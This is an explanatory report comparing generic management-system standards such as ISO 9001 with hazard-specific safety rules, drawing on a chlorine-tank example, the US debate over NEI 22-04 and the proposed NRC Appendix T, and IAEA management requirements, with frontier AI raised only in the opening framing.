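# Generic management systems and hazard-specific safety rules in nuclear plants, chemical plants and frontier AI companies

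## Management standards and hazard-specific safety rules

Companies that run nuclear reactors, refineries and chemical plants usually work under two kinds of rule at once. Generic management-system standards describe how any organisation should set policy, assign duties, check results and improve. The best known is ISO 9001, the voluntary quality standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Regulators and international bodies write hazard-specific rules, each for one source of severe harm. For example, the safety requirements of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) cover nuclear facilities, while the process safety standard of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the European Union's Seveso III Directive cover sites that hold dangerous chemicals. Layering means using both kinds of rule in one organisation.

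Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, now also have both a general AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, and a newer, less settled set of rules for severe hazards. Whether they can learn anything from reactors and refineries depends on what each kind of rule contributes and whether a company that has one still needs the other.

### How a generic standard works

The procedures that bind drafting committees at ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define a generic management standard as one "designed to be widely applicable across economic sectors" and across organisations of every type and size (ISO/IEC, 2026). They define a management system as the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to run some part of its affairs, together with its structure and division of duties.

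ISO's management standards share a ten-clause structure. The first three clauses cover scope, references and definitions. The working part is clauses 4 to 10, which ANSI (the American National Standards Institute) lists as context of the organisation, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. The certification company DQS's *Definition of High Level Structure* points out that these seven clauses also contain the plan-do-check-act cycle. In this cycle, managers decide what they want and how to get it, carry that out, check whether it worked, correct what did not, and begin again with what they have learned.

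Suppose a firm that makes water-treatment chemicals at the edge of a town adopts ISO 45001, the standard for health and safety at work. The firm keeps sixty tonnes of chlorine, a toxic gas, liquefied under pressure in a single steel tank. Under "context", its managers list the people with a stake in the firm's health and safety, decide which of their requirements the system will address, and set the system's boundary. Under "leadership", the directors adopt a policy and supply the money and staff. These two clauses set the conditions for a plan-do-check-act cycle, which the remaining clauses follow. In the planning step, the managers identify risks and set objectives. Support (training, documents, competent people) and operation form the "do" step. Performance evaluation is the "check" step, carried out through measurement, internal audits and periodic reviews by top management. Improvement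 is the "act" step, in which somebody has to find and remove the cause of any departure from the requirements.

Very little of this is specific to chlorine. ISO's *Harmonized structure for MSS with guidance for use*, a 2023 draft of the text common to all these standards, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which covers a late delivery as well as a burst tank. An objective is a result the organisation sets for itself. Effectiveness is the extent to which the organisation does what it planned and gets the results it planned, so a firm is judged largely against criteria it sets itself.

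ISO and IEC go further and forbid their committees to include product specifications, test methods or performance levels (meaning the setting of limits) in a management standard. An earlier edition of the rules had the same exclusion (ISO/IEC, 2021). Strictly, the ban covers limits on the products and services that the organisation provides, so it does not apply to the chlorine tank. But a standard that must also fit the bakery could hardly specify a pressure valve.

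### What the three main standards aim at

ANSI's *ISO 9001:2026* describes the purpose of ISO 9001 as assuring that products and services consistently meet customer and regulatory requirements, and reports that over one million organisations in 189 countries use it. The 2026 edition, which replaced the 2015 edition, keeps the core framework but adds requirements on quality culture and ethical behaviour, treats risks separately from opportunities, and strengthens the handling of changes to the quality system.

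The new edition of ISO 14001 is intended for organisations that want to manage their environmental responsibilities systematically and improve their environmental performance (ISO, 2026). ISO 45001 calls for a policy of preventing work-related injury and ill health and providing safe workplaces.

Because the three standards share a structure, a firm can run them as one system. When it introduced the new ISO 14001, ISO listed internal audits, leadership reviews and risk management among the processes a firm can coordinate across standards instead of managing separately. This saves work, which is a large part of the appeal of generic standards to companies that already have a lot of paperwork.

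Of ISO 9001, ISO 14001 and ISO 45001, ISO 14001 comes closest to covering a cloud of chlorine that drifts into a town, since a gas release is pollution. ISO's draft names customers as the main interested party for ISO 9001 and workers as the main one for ISO 45001, though not the only one in either case. The draft also lists neighbours and community groups among the parties that committees may want to consider when they write a standard. It says that an interested party's wishes do not automatically become requirements. The firm must meet those that the law imposes and decides which of the rest to take on. The system can therefore include the townspeople, but without a law on the subject their place in it depends a good deal on the firm's managers.

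### Certification

A firm can follow ISO 9001 without being certified, but most of the commercial value comes from certification. ISO defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO does not certify anyone itself. The company chooses an outside certification body and normally pays for the audit.

An accreditation body, usually the national one in the country where the certifier issues the certificate, checks that the certifier works to international standards. ISO recommends that certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for auditing and certifying management systems. An international association, Global Accreditation Cooperation, sits above the national bodies and has taken over the role of the International Accreditation Forum (IAF). Accreditation is optional, and ISO says that a certifier without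 it is not necessarily disreputable.

Firms pay their own certifiers, so a certifier that fails its clients may lose them to a more lenient competitor. Accreditation is the main safeguard against this. Researchers have compared the accident records of certified and uncertified firms to find out how well it works.

An auditor has only days in the plant, so she works by sample. At the chlorine firm she might pull a dozen maintenance records from the past year and a few training files, ask an operator to talk her through the emergency procedure, and follow one accident report from the first entry to the final repair. If the records match the firm's procedures, and the procedures match the clauses of the standard, she has her evidence of conformity. She can miss problems in the records she did not pull. She can also miss a failure to do something that neither the standard nor the firm's procedures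 mention, and more sampling would not reveal it, because an audit only compares evidence with a set of requirements.

The firm also sets the boundary of its own management system, and a certificate covers only that defined scope. Our chlorine firm could in principle certify its packing hall and leave out the tank. ISO's draft warns that a system's credibility depends on an appropriate choice of boundaries and that the statement of scope should not mislead.

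*Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, a joint communiqué from IAF and ISO, says that customers of a certified firm should be able to expect products that consistently meet their requirements and the law's, within the certificate's defined scope. The certificate gives confidence that the firm has specified what its products must be like, monitors them, corrects faults and looks for their causes. It does not guarantee that every item will conform or that the product is better than a competitor's, and it does not certify the product itself. The counterpart communiqué on ISO 14001 similarly notes that the standard defines requirements for the management system and not specific levels of environmental performance. IAF (2019) announced a broader document to replace both communiqués.

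Product certification is a separate service from management system certification. IAF describes product certification as verifying that a product meets the requirements in a contract, regulation or specification. In *ISO Quality Management System*, a set of slides on nuclear purchasing, Sims (2025) says a buyer may not accept a supplier based on its ISO certificate alone. He says the certificate can simplify the approval, but it covers only the management system, and the buyer has to be the expert on the part it is buying.

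### What a hazard-specific rule adds

If a fire heats the chlorine tank or somebody overfills it, the pressure inside rises. A relief valve should open before the steel gives way. The valve cannot release the gas into the open air, so a pipe carries it to a scrubber, a vessel in which an alkaline solution neutralises the chlorine. The valve has to release gas as fast as the worst foreseeable event can produce it, and the scrubber has to handle all the gas the valve releases.

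An auditor applying a generic standard checks whether the firm has a process for finding and treating risks, whether competent people carried it out, and whether anyone followed up on the agreed actions. An inspector applying a hazard-specific rule checks a particular piece of equipment, such as a tank. The inspector asks whether the tank has a relief valve, at what pressure the valve opens, which fire the engineer assumed when sizing it, where the calculation is, and when someone last tested the valve.

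A hypothetical rule for such tanks might apply to any site with more than ten tonnes of chlorine. The operator would have to analyse both fire and overfilling, and fit a relief system that can handle the worse of the two. The regulator would have to approve the design before the first delivery, and an inspector would have to examine the valve every year. These provisions settle matters that a generic standard leaves to the firm: when special precautions become compulsory, which accidents the firm must consider, how much protection is enough, and who outside the firm must agree.

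Suppose the firm installs a faster filling pump. Its staff complete the change form, collect four signatures, retrain the operators and file every document, but nobody recalculates the required size of the relief valve, which is now too small. An auditor who samples this change may well conclude that the firm administered it very well. The missing calculation violates the hazard-specific rule, and an inspector who knows to look for it will probably find the violation.

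The example somewhat understates what a good management system can do. A firm with one would have had a change procedure that required the calculation, and an engineer competent to do it. The tank can also fail in ways the invented rule doesn't cover. Wet chlorine corrodes steel, so moisture in a pipe could cause a leak without any fire or overfilling. The inspector may check every item on his list and miss the problem, while a firm that routinely looks for its own risks may find it early.

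The two kinds of rule also overlap. Hazard-specific rules often include management requirements, such as training, internal audits and the review of changes. Generic standards can in turn require compliance with hazard-specific rules. ISO 9001, for example, requires a firm to meet the legal requirements that apply to its products, and Sims relies on this clause to argue that a supplier can use ISO standards to satisfy US nuclear quality rules. The argument is sound, but it depends on the nuclear rules already existing, because the clause adds no hazard-specific requirements where none have been written.

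ISO also publishes sector-specific management standards, such as ISO 13485 for medical devices and ISO 29001 for petroleum, which add requirements for one industry to a generic base. These fit the general system more closely to the industry's hazards. But they are still management standards, so they too exclude performance limits, and ISO/IEC require them to build on the generic text without altering or contradicting it.

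### The disagreement

One view holds that a good general system makes much hazard-specific regulation redundant. On this view, the engineers at the chlorine firm know their tank better than any outside rule-writer. A system that obliges them to look for risks, put competent people in charge and correct their mistakes will lead them to the relief valve and the damp pipe anyway. A second set of requirements, with its own vocabulary and audits, then takes up time they could have spent on the plant. ISO's own policy leans slightly in this direction. ISO/IEC want a generic standard to cover enough ground to "eliminate or minimize the need for sector-specific variances", although they are referring to other management standards, not the law.

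Duplicating quality programmes can itself do harm. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Utilization of ISO 9001 and Other Non-nuclear Suppliers for Safety-related Applications* (2025) reports that American nuclear plants face a shortage of qualified suppliers, partly because established industrial firms are reluctant to add a nuclear quality programme to the one they already have. If the extra programme leaves fewer firms willing to make safety equipment, it may not make anybody safer. The Institute is the industry's trade body and has an interest in cheaper parts, but its proposal is modest. Buyers would start from ISO 9001, look for gaps, and fill them with supplementary nuclear requirements.

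The opposing view is that a general system can run perfectly while the main hazard goes uncontrolled. The chlorine firm might aim to halve hand injuries, use training and better gloves, measure the results, and succeed. Its audits could be clean and its directors could review the figures every quarter, even though the relief valve is too small. The system would still have done well by the measure of effectiveness in ISO's common text.

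Defenders of the generic standard can fairly reply that a firm whose risk assessment overlooks sixty tonnes of chlorine has not run its system perfectly, because it has botched the planning clause. This seems right as a reading of the standard. But an auditor still has to notice the omission, which takes knowledge of chlorine that the standard does not provide. She may have that knowledge anyway, and a good certifier would try to send someone who does, but the town then depends on her expertise rather than on the standard.

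The choice between general management standards and hazard-specific rules depends largely on whether firms that follow only a general process reliably find and control their worst hazard when no outsider has named it. Accident records and the reasons particular plants failed are evidence on this question. The choice also depends on how much the rule-writer knows. Engineers understand pressure relief well enough that a regulator can specify an adequate valve and send someone to check it. For a hazard that nobody yet understands as well, a detailed rule might require the wrong precaution, and a general duty to look for risks could be the better option for a time, or the only one available.

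## United States reactors: whether ISO 9001 can replace nuclear quality assurance

Anyone who runs a nuclear reactor in the United States must have a quality assurance programme, meaning planned, documented actions that give confidence an item will perform as required. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, sets the requirements for this programme in Appendix B to Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, Appendix B has governed nuclear plants since 1970. Engineers have argued for more than thirty years about whether a supplier that already has an ISO 9001 system needs a separate nuclear programme.

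### Appendix B and NQA-1

Appendix B applies only to safety-related items, which are the structures, systems and components that a plant relies on to prevent or limit a serious accident. One example is the pump that would flood an overheating core. The appendix covers every activity that could affect the safety function of these items, including design, purchasing, welding, storage, testing and repair.

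A nuclear quality programme must meet 18 criteria, according to an NRC presentation. The first cover the company's organisation, the programme itself, design control, purchasing, written instructions and documents. Others cover how staff identify parts, control special processes such as welding, inspect, test, calibrate their instruments and store what they have made. The rest cover corrective action, records, audits and items that fail their specification. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) makes carrying out the programme a condition of a reactor's operating licence, so a company that neglects it breaches the licence.

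Appendix B contains no pressures, temperatures or wall thicknesses, and most of its headings would fit in ISO 9001. *ISO 9000 and 10CFR50, appendix B*, a 1993 conference paper, called proof of conformance to the two "in large part identical". Appendix B is a nuclear rule mostly because it applies to particular equipment and has the force of a licence condition. It also requires independent checks in places where ISO 9001 leaves the decision to the firm.

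Other NRC rules set the technical limits, and nobody in this dispute proposes to drop them. Under the Nuclear Energy Institute's plan for buying from ISO 9001 suppliers, equipment would still have to withstand earthquakes and accident conditions and meet the engineering codes. The American argument is therefore about whether a generic management standard can replace a nuclear management rule. A management rule should be the easiest kind to replace, so if a generic standard can't replace this one, it is unlikely to replace a technical rule, such as one about relief valves.

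Appendix B is brief, so most firms work from a more detailed quality assurance standard, NQA-1, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). ASME (2025) describes NQA-1 as the only consensus standard for quality assurance written specifically for the nuclear industry, and as stricter than ISO 9001 on design verification, purchasing, training, audits and the handling of faulty items. NQA-1 and its predecessors are the only standards that the NRC has endorsed as satisfying Appendix B. A company may propose another method, but it must give the NRC's staff enough information to verify that the method complies.

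### Buying ordinary parts

A plant can also buy an ordinary industrial part from a firm with no nuclear programme and qualify the part itself for safety-related use. This process is called commercial-grade dedication. The buyer's engineers first identify the part's critical characteristics, which are the properties it must have to do its safety job. For a bolt, these might be the alloy, dimensions and strength. The engineers then verify each characteristic by testing the part, inspecting it, or surveying the supplier's factory to check whether the supplier controls that characteristic.

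ISO 9001 firms have long sold to American reactors by this route. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for utilities, wrote guidance for such purchases in 2001. *Dedicating Commercial-Grade Items Procured From ISO 9000 Suppliers* describes a shrinking market in which many American suppliers had abandoned their Appendix B programmes for quality systems with wider international acceptance. It draws on an assessment of how certifiers gain accreditation and how they certify suppliers.

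### The NRC's comparison of 2003

In 2003, NRC staff compared the 2000 edition of ISO 9001 with Appendix B in *Approaches for Adopting More Widely Accepted International Quality Standards* (SECY-03-0117). They also considered how the agency might fit the standard into its rules for safety-related components.

According to Sims, the staff found ISO 9001 less definite on design control, software, configuration control (keeping the equipment in line with its approved design) and decisions about nonconforming items (those that fail their specification). The staff also found looser requirements for internal and external audits, and for the training, qualification and evaluation of personnel.

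When a pump casting comes out two millimetres too thin, somebody has to decide whether to scrap it, repair it or use it as it is. A sensible foreman can make that decision for a garden pump, but a reactor's emergency cooling pump requires someone who knows how the pump behaves in an accident.

According to Sims, the staff thought that plant owners could buy safety-related items from ISO 9001 suppliers if the owners provided additional controls, where necessary, within their own quality assurance programmes. The staff expected quality requirements to supplement the ISO system. They also noted the success of sector-specific standards such as AS9100, the aerospace version of ISO 9001. ISO 19443, the equivalent for nuclear suppliers, came later.

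EPRI's own comparison, made in the same year, was more favorable to ISO 9001. It found one definitive gap, the lack of independent inspection, and other places where Appendix B was only more explicit. The result of such a comparison depends largely on whether the analyst counts duties that ISO 9001 implies but does not state. A generous reader will count them, but a regulator who may have to enforce them probably won't.

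Both sides of the present dispute cite the NRC's paper. Nichol (2025), writing for the Institute in *Request for Endorsement and Fee Exemption for NEI 22-04, Revision 0*, tells the NRC that the agency's staff recognised that ISO 9001 programmes can meet expectations with "targeted enhancements". ASME tells the NRC that the staff found ISO 9001 insufficiently rigorous unless "extensively supplemented". Both agree that ISO 9001 is not enough alone but might be with additions, and they differ over how much the buyer has to add.

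### How NEI 22-04 works

The Nuclear Energy Institute tried to specify those additions in its proposal NEI 22-04, published in May 2025. Only a buyer with its own Appendix B programme may use it. The buyer can be a plant owner or an established nuclear supplier, and it remains responsible for the purchase throughout.

The buyer identifies the item it needs and lists every requirement the item must meet. It sends a detailed questionnaire to possible suppliers and keeps those that look capable. It then carries out a gap assessment, which is like an audit but produces a list of differences from Appendix B instead of formal findings against the supplier. A qualified lead auditor who knows the nuclear rules must lead the team, which includes technical specialists where needed. The team must examine the supplier's practices as well as its quality manual.

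Next, the buyer sends the supplier a request that includes the extra controls, and the supplier decides whether it wants the work and at what price. If they agree, the purchase order makes the controls contractual duties. The buyer audits the supplier from time to time to check that it follows them.

The Institute first broke the 18 criteria of Appendix B into 44 requirements and compared each with the 2015 edition of ISO 9001. It judged that ISO 9001 meets 35 of them. The buyer must always add something to meet the other nine.

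| What Appendix B requires | What ISO 9001:2015 leaves open | What the buyer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for delegated work | Implies that the supplier keeps it, without stating so | An explicit statement that it does |
| Quality staff with authority, access to management and independence from cost and schedule | No such independence or access, and no list of quality functions | The functions, the independence they need and, if necessary, an organisation chart |
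| A documented programme that complies with nuclear rules | No list of specific procedures | Submission of the procedures for the project |
| Procedures for coordination among design organisations | Only a duty to consider such controls | A description of who designs what and how they coordinate |
| Independent verification of the design | Designers may verify their own work, and tests need not cover the worst conditions | Verification by someone else, and tests under the most adverse conditions |
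| Control of design changes as strict as for the original design, with the original designers' approval | Control only as far as conformity requires | Confirmation that the supplier has such a process |
| Appendix B programmes at subcontractors, where necessary | Controls that depend on the subcontractor's effect on the product | Controls on subcontracted work, or subcontractors that the buyer approves |
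| Qualified people and procedures for special processes | No explicit duty to qualify either | Specific process requirements, or a supplier that the buyer approves |
| Inspection by people who did not do the work | No explicit inspection programme and no independence | Both |

The Institute counts 35 requirements as met. For 23 of them, it suggests further controls that the buyer can choose to apply, such as reviewing the supplier's documents or checking how the supplier trains people. In its view, the other 12 need no further controls.

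The score of 35 out of 44 is less exact than it sounds. Appendix B requires controls in proportion to an item's importance to safety. The Institute counts ISO 9001 as meeting this requirement, even though it notes that the standard "is not explicitly focused on nuclear safety related activities". ISO 9001 also doesn't list specific procedures that a firm must write down. The Institute counts this as a gap when assessing the quality programme as a whole, but as compliance when assessing working instructions. There may be good reasons for each decision, but a stricter analyst could easily have found a dozen or more gaps.

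Of the areas of concern on the NRC staff's 2003 list, only design control is clearly among the nine gaps. The Institute counts ISO 9001 as compliant on nonconforming items, audits and training. None of the 44 requirements mentions software, presumably because the Institute took them from a 1970 text. Some of the difference from 2003 may reflect real changes in ISO 9001, which ISO revised in 2008 and 2015. But some of the additions that NRC staff expected in 2003 would now depend on whether a particular buyer thought of them.

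Suppliers that move to the 2026 edition will require a new comparison. The same method would still work, because the Institute wrote its checklist for use with any quality standard, including those of the oil, gas and chemical industries.

### A valve from an ISO 9001 supplier

Suppose a nuclear plant needs a valve for the line that carries emergency cooling water to the core. The valve stays shut for years at a time. After a pipe break, it must open fully within ten seconds against high pressure, surrounded by hot steam, with less than the normal voltage at its motor and perhaps just after an earthquake. A company that has made good refinery valves for forty years and holds an ISO 9001 certificate wants to supply the valve.

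The buyer's team spends a few days at the factory and finds that drawings are up to date, gauges are calibrated, and every casting has a number that traces it to its melt. When a batch fails, the staff look for the cause. A working ISO 9001 system normally includes these practices, so the buyer doesn't have to create them.

The team also finds that the engineer who calculated the force needed to open the valve checked the calculation himself. The factory tests its valves with cold water at normal voltage. Machinists inspect their own work, and the quality manager reports to a production manager who has a shipping target. The welders are experienced, but nobody has formally qualified the welding procedure. An outside foundry makes the castings under its own quality system. An ISO 9001 auditor could accept all of these arrangements, and most of them may well be acceptable for a refinery valve.

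The purchase order therefore has to require that a second engineer verify the calculation and that a prototype open under the worst combination of pressure, heat and low voltage. It must specify the welding codes, the welders' qualifications and the records the buyer wants to see. It must also require that an inspector who did not machine the valve measure it, and that the supplier put someone in charge of quality who can take problems to the production manager's superiors. Under the order, the buyer either approves the foundry or supplies the castings, and work stops at certain hold points until the buyer's representative has witnessed a test.

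The order also requires the supplier to tell the buyer about faults found after delivery. The buyer needs to know about these faults to judge whether it must report them under Part 21, another NRC regulation, which covers defects in safety-related items.

Even with all this in the contract, the supplier still doesn't know what a reactor accident does to a valve. The Nuclear Energy Institute says that ISO 9001 suppliers "do not have the knowledge needed to ensure the design is suitable" for nuclear use. The buyer remains responsible for ensuring that it is. For example, two years later the supplier might switch to a cheaper valve-stem grease that works well in refineries but stiffens under radiation. ISO 9001 requires the supplier to review the change, but the supplier would find no problem because it has no experience of radiation. Whether anyone stops the change would depend on how the buyer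 worded the clause about design changes.

Under commercial-grade dedication, the buyer would order the same valve from the catalogue, then list its critical characteristics (the body material, wall thickness, opening time and motor force) and verify each one. If the motor unit contains a small digital controller that the catalogue doesn't mention, and nobody adds it to the list, the valve can pass every test and still have a software fault that appears only when the voltage drops. Under an NEI 22-04 contract, the buyer is more likely to learn about the controller because the buyer's engineers talk to the valve's designers, but someone still has to ask about it.

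The third possibility is to buy from a supplier with a full NQA-1 programme. Independent checks and qualified procedures would be part of the supplier's normal operations, so the buyer would have much less to write into the order. But the buyer would also have fewer suppliers to choose from, which is the industry's main complaint.

### The shortage and the failed dedications

Nichol calls the shortage of NQA-1 suppliers critical and expects demand to grow with new reactor designs, higher output from existing plants and the possible restart of closed ones. The Institute attributes the shortage to plant closures early in this century and to the cost of maintaining a nuclear programme for what then looked like a dying market. EPRI's account of suppliers leaving around 2001 fits this explanation well and was written before anyone used it to argue for NEI 22-04. But Nichol's letter gives no figures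 for suppliers, delays or prices, so the only evidence for the size of the shortage is the testimony of people who want the rule relaxed.

It is also unclear how far NEI 22-04 would reduce the shortage. A firm that sells one valve a year to a nuclear plant would surely prefer a few pages of contract terms to a permanent second quality programme. But the Institute expects buyers to differ in what they ask for, so a firm with twenty nuclear customers could face twenty sets of supplementary requirements and twenty teams of visiting auditors. Such a firm might prefer a single demanding standard.

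The Institute's second argument is that buyers are doing dedication badly. In 2025 the NRC issued Information Notice 2025-06 to pass on lessons from its inspections of dedication at nuclear power plants. Richter (2026), in *A 21st Century Nuclear Industry Needs a 21st Century Quality Approach*, takes the notice as evidence that dedication "is failing in practice". He lists repeated findings of unidentified critical characteristics, missing documents and uncontrolled embedded digital devices. He blames these failures on buying items built to unknown requirements, not on the manufacturers' ISO 9001 systems. He argues that the present insistence on NQA-1 pushes plants towards dedication, which he considers riskier than letting an ISO 9001 supplier build to nuclear requirements from the start.

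This argument is right that telling a manufacturer in advance what you need is better than reconstructing it from the finished part, as the hidden controller in the valve's motor shows. But the failures Richter lists are failures by buyers, and an engineer who overlooks a critical characteristic when dedicating a valve can also overlook it when writing the purchase order. In some respects NEI 22-04 requires more judgement from the buyer than dedication does, because the buyer must also assess the supplier's whole quality programme and decide which optional controls it needs. And a collection of inspection findings doesn't show how often dedication goes wrong, or whether contracts with ISO 9001 suppliers would go wrong less often.

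The Institute has also changed its position somewhat. In May 2025 it said that dedication was effective and criticised it mainly as an inefficient way to enlarge the supply chain. Eight months later Richter, who led the work on NEI 22-04, told his audience that dedication was failing. The inspection notice may explain the change, but the earlier statement deserves some weight.

Richter wants to go much further than NEI 22-04. He regards Appendix B as a checklist from the era of reactor construction that favours inspection over prevention and paperwork over performance. He proposes that NRC regulations include a general requirement for a quality management system, which a company could meet by following ISO 9001, ISO 19443, NQA-1 or equivalent aerospace or petroleum standards. Industry practice would supply the details, and the NRC would oversee outcomes. He says leadership has the biggest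 impact on quality, and that how well a company carries out its standard matters more than which one it chooses.

Richter is probably right that a well-run ISO 9001 firm makes better valves than a badly run NQA-1 firm. But oversight by outcome is hard to apply to an emergency valve, which may never have to open in an accident during its whole life. If it does, discovering a defect then would be dangerous. Until then, the regulator has only substitutes such as test results, inspections and records of who checked what. Richter's case is much stronger for ordinary equipment that runs every day, because defects show up quickly and a regulator can count them.

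### ASME's objection

In a September 2025 letter, ASME asked the NRC to reject NEI 22-04. Its committee on nuclear quality assurance argued that the proposal would replace a safety-based model with a commercial one based on flexibility and efficiency. The committee said the change could weaken design control, make audits less effective, reduce the quality of software and materials, and lower the qualifications of personnel. It accepted that suppliers are scarce but thought the remedy was to make NQA-1 easier to adopt, and it promised clearer language, new guidance, more training and streamlined audits.

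ASME publishes NQA-1, so it has as much of a stake in the answer as the Institute has. Its letter cites no faulty parts from ISO 9001 suppliers and lists only consequences that could happen. In places it argues against replacing Appendix B with ISO 9001, which is a simpler proposal than the one the Institute made. Under NEI 22-04, the buyer keeps its Appendix B programme, and the contract must restore independent design verification, qualified welding procedures and independent inspection, which covers much of what ASME fears losing.

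The worry about audits, software and training is harder to dismiss. In 2003 the NRC's staff found ISO 9001 loose on these subjects, and none of them is among the nine gaps that a buyer must close. A careful buyer would deal with them anyway, but a hurried one with a reactor under construction and only one willing supplier might rely on the Institute's judgement that ISO 9001 is compliant on these subjects. The NRC could meet this objection by endorsing NEI 22-04 on condition that buyers always add requirements on them.

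Independence from cost and schedule is also difficult to secure by contract. The valve maker can name a quality manager with authority to overrule production on one nuclear order, but he may be reluctant to use it because he will still work for the same production manager on all the others. NQA-1 has the advantage of requiring a permanent programme, which can shape how a firm works between orders in ways that a gap analysis does not really capture.

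ASME's alternative of clearer wording and more training may bring some suppliers back. But suppliers left even though, according to ASME, the industry has had NQA-1 and its predecessors for over fifty years. The Institute can reasonably ask why ASME's approach would work now when the cost of a separate programme would remain.

The NRC does not appear to have decided whether ISO 9001 can replace nuclear quality assurance. Diaz-Castillo's *NRC QA Update*, a set of undated slides that mentions the 2025 inspection notice, lists the review of NEI 22-04 as ongoing. For now, parts from ISO 9001 suppliers still enter safety-related systems through dedication or under the buyer's own quality programme.

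### The proposed Appendix T

Meanwhile, the NRC has proposed changing the rule itself. President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 directed the agency to revise its regulations wholesale. One result was *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule of more than 550 pages that the agency released on 1 July 2026. Its 17 main measures include a new Appendix T, "Streamlined Quality Assurance Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants and Fuel Reprocessing Plants".

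Applicants that meet certain conditions could choose Appendix T in place of Appendix B. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports that the proposal responds to concerns about how Appendix B fits modern practice. Power Magazine connects it with reactors that a company intends to build repeatedly to one design, which would benefit from a repeatable licensing and construction process.

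The new criteria would be performance-based, which roughly means they would specify the result and leave the method open. A performance-based criterion might require a company to catch design errors before it builds anything. One company might do this by having a second engineer check every calculation, which a prescriptive criterion might require, and another might use automated checks and a prototype. The NRC also wants to adopt quality assurance terms and methods from other industries, which should make the rule easier for ISO 9001 firms to understand, but an ISO 9001 certificate would not necessarily satisfy it.

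Appendix T would give explicit directions for a graded approach, in which stricter controls apply where failure would do more harm. Appendix B already ties the extent of control to an item's importance to safety, and ASME says that NQA-1 has a graded approach built in, but Appendix T would make it clearer when a company may do less. If that works, the emergency valve would keep its independent checks, a less important component would need less paperwork, and much of the industry's complaint about cost would go away without a decision on whether ISO 9001 is good enough.

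The proposal's discussion of Appendix T also has a section on quality assurance for software used in design and analysis and for digital items important to safety, a subject the Institute's 44 requirements leave out. The undeclared controller in the valve's motor seems to fall under this section.

The most consequential provision may be that the NRC would remove its own oversight of suppliers and vendors "when appropriate". At present it has a branch for quality assurance and vendor inspection, to which Diaz-Castillo belongs, and federal inspectors can visit factories that make safety-related parts. Without these inspections, the buyer's audits would be the main outside check on a factory. This has some merit, because the buyer knows what the part is for, could lose its licence and can refuse to pay. But the buyer, unlike a federal inspector, also has an interest in getting the part on time.

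This matters more if the NRC also endorses NEI 22-04, because both proposals rely on the buyer's competence. With both in force, a new reactor could contain safety-related parts from factories where the buyer's team were the only visitors who knew anything about reactors. The evidence on buyers' competence is not very reassuring, since buyers were responsible for the failures in dedication. But the NRC found those failures by inspecting the plants, whereas Appendix T is aimed at oversight of suppliers. If the agency keeps inspecting how plants buy their equipment, it could still catch a careless buyer, though perhaps only after the part is installed.

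The NRC estimates that the whole package would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion before discounting, or about $800 million at a discount rate of 7 per cent. These figures cover everything from siting to licence renewal, so they don't show how much Appendix T alone would save.

The proposed rule appeared in the Federal Register on 16 July 2026, and the comment period closed on 31 August. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which follows the NRC's schedule, lists 26 February 2027 as the planned date of the final rule. A separate NRC proposal of September 2026 would, among many other things, clarify and update the requirements for reporting defects and noncompliance (Hale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). Until the NRC completes these rules, buyers of safety-related valves must still meet Appendix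 B.

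## International nuclear practice: IAEA requirements and ISO 19443

Many nuclear regulators outside the United States draw on IAEA safety standards. Danielson (2010), in *An International Effort to Develop Guidance*, reported that American regulators were not changing their rules to adopt the IAEA's management requirements, while customers abroad were writing the American standard NQA-1 into their contracts. A valve maker that sells both in the United States and abroad may therefore have to meet both American and IAEA-based requirements.

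### From quality assurance to management systems

The IAEA, like the NRC, began with quality assurance, the subject of its 1996 code, 50-C-Q. In 2006 it replaced the code with GS-R-3, *The Management System for Facilities and Activities*. GS-R-3 applied to all of an organisation's work and required one system that brought together safety, health, the environment, security, quality and economics.

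Suppose a reactor's owner wants to save money by cutting maintenance staff by a fifth. A quality assurance programme controls how the remaining mechanics overhaul a pump, who inspects it and what they record, but it does little to help managers decide whether to make the cut. Under GS-R-3, budgeting and maintenance are part of the same management system, so managers have to assess how the cut would affect safety.

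GS-R-3's broader scope left less room for detail. The IAEA and ASME compared it with NQA-1 line by line, and Danielson lists the NQA-1 requirements that had no counterpart in GS-R-3, including design control (beyond general rules for managing any process), software design, the qualification of inspectors and auditors, and the purchase of commercial-grade items. The IAEA and ASME also advised users of GS-R-3 to address the independence of the people who verify work. NQA-1, in turn, had no counterpart to GS-R-3's requirement on safety culture, meaning the shared values and habits that determine how seriously people in an organisation take safety.

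Several of these gaps are the same ones that American analysts found in ISO 9001, even though ISO 9001 is a generic management standard and the IAEA deals only with nuclear matters.

IAEA's *DS456 resolution table* (2015) records comments on the draft that would replace GS-R-3. One reviewer said that GS-R-3 follows the structure of the ISO 9000 series and suggested using ISO as a reference again, because most of the organisations concerned already had a management system. The drafters agreed to reorder the document, but they put responsibility and leadership for safety first.

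The IAEA's board approved the new document in June 2016 as GSR Part 2. It was the last of seven sets of general safety requirements to be revised in a process that began in 2008, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights senior management's role in maintaining safety*. Juan Carlos Lentijo, a deputy director general of the IAEA, said the update made clear that chief executives, not just control room staff, were responsible for putting safety first.

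### What GSR Part 2 requires

The IAEA's *Leadership and Management for Safety* (GSR Part 2, 2016) sets out 14 requirements in 26 pages. The first requires the licensee, starting with its senior managers, to ensure that people and the environment are protected from the harmful effects of radiation. Managers must also show leadership, which the IAEA defines as using one's abilities to influence other people's commitment to safety. It defines management separately, as the formal job of getting work done according to requirements, plans and resources.

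GSR Part 2 requires senior managers to set up a single management system that integrates safety with health, the environment, security, quality, human and organisational factors, and social and economic goals, "so that safety is not compromised". This priority for safety is probably the most important difference from ISO 9001. For example, a technician might report an odd vibration in a backup pump two days before a reactor is due to restart after refuelling, when every day of delay is expensive. ISO 9001 requires the company to control faulty equipment and meet its legal obligations, but unlike GSR Part 2, it doesn't rank safety above delivering electricity on time.

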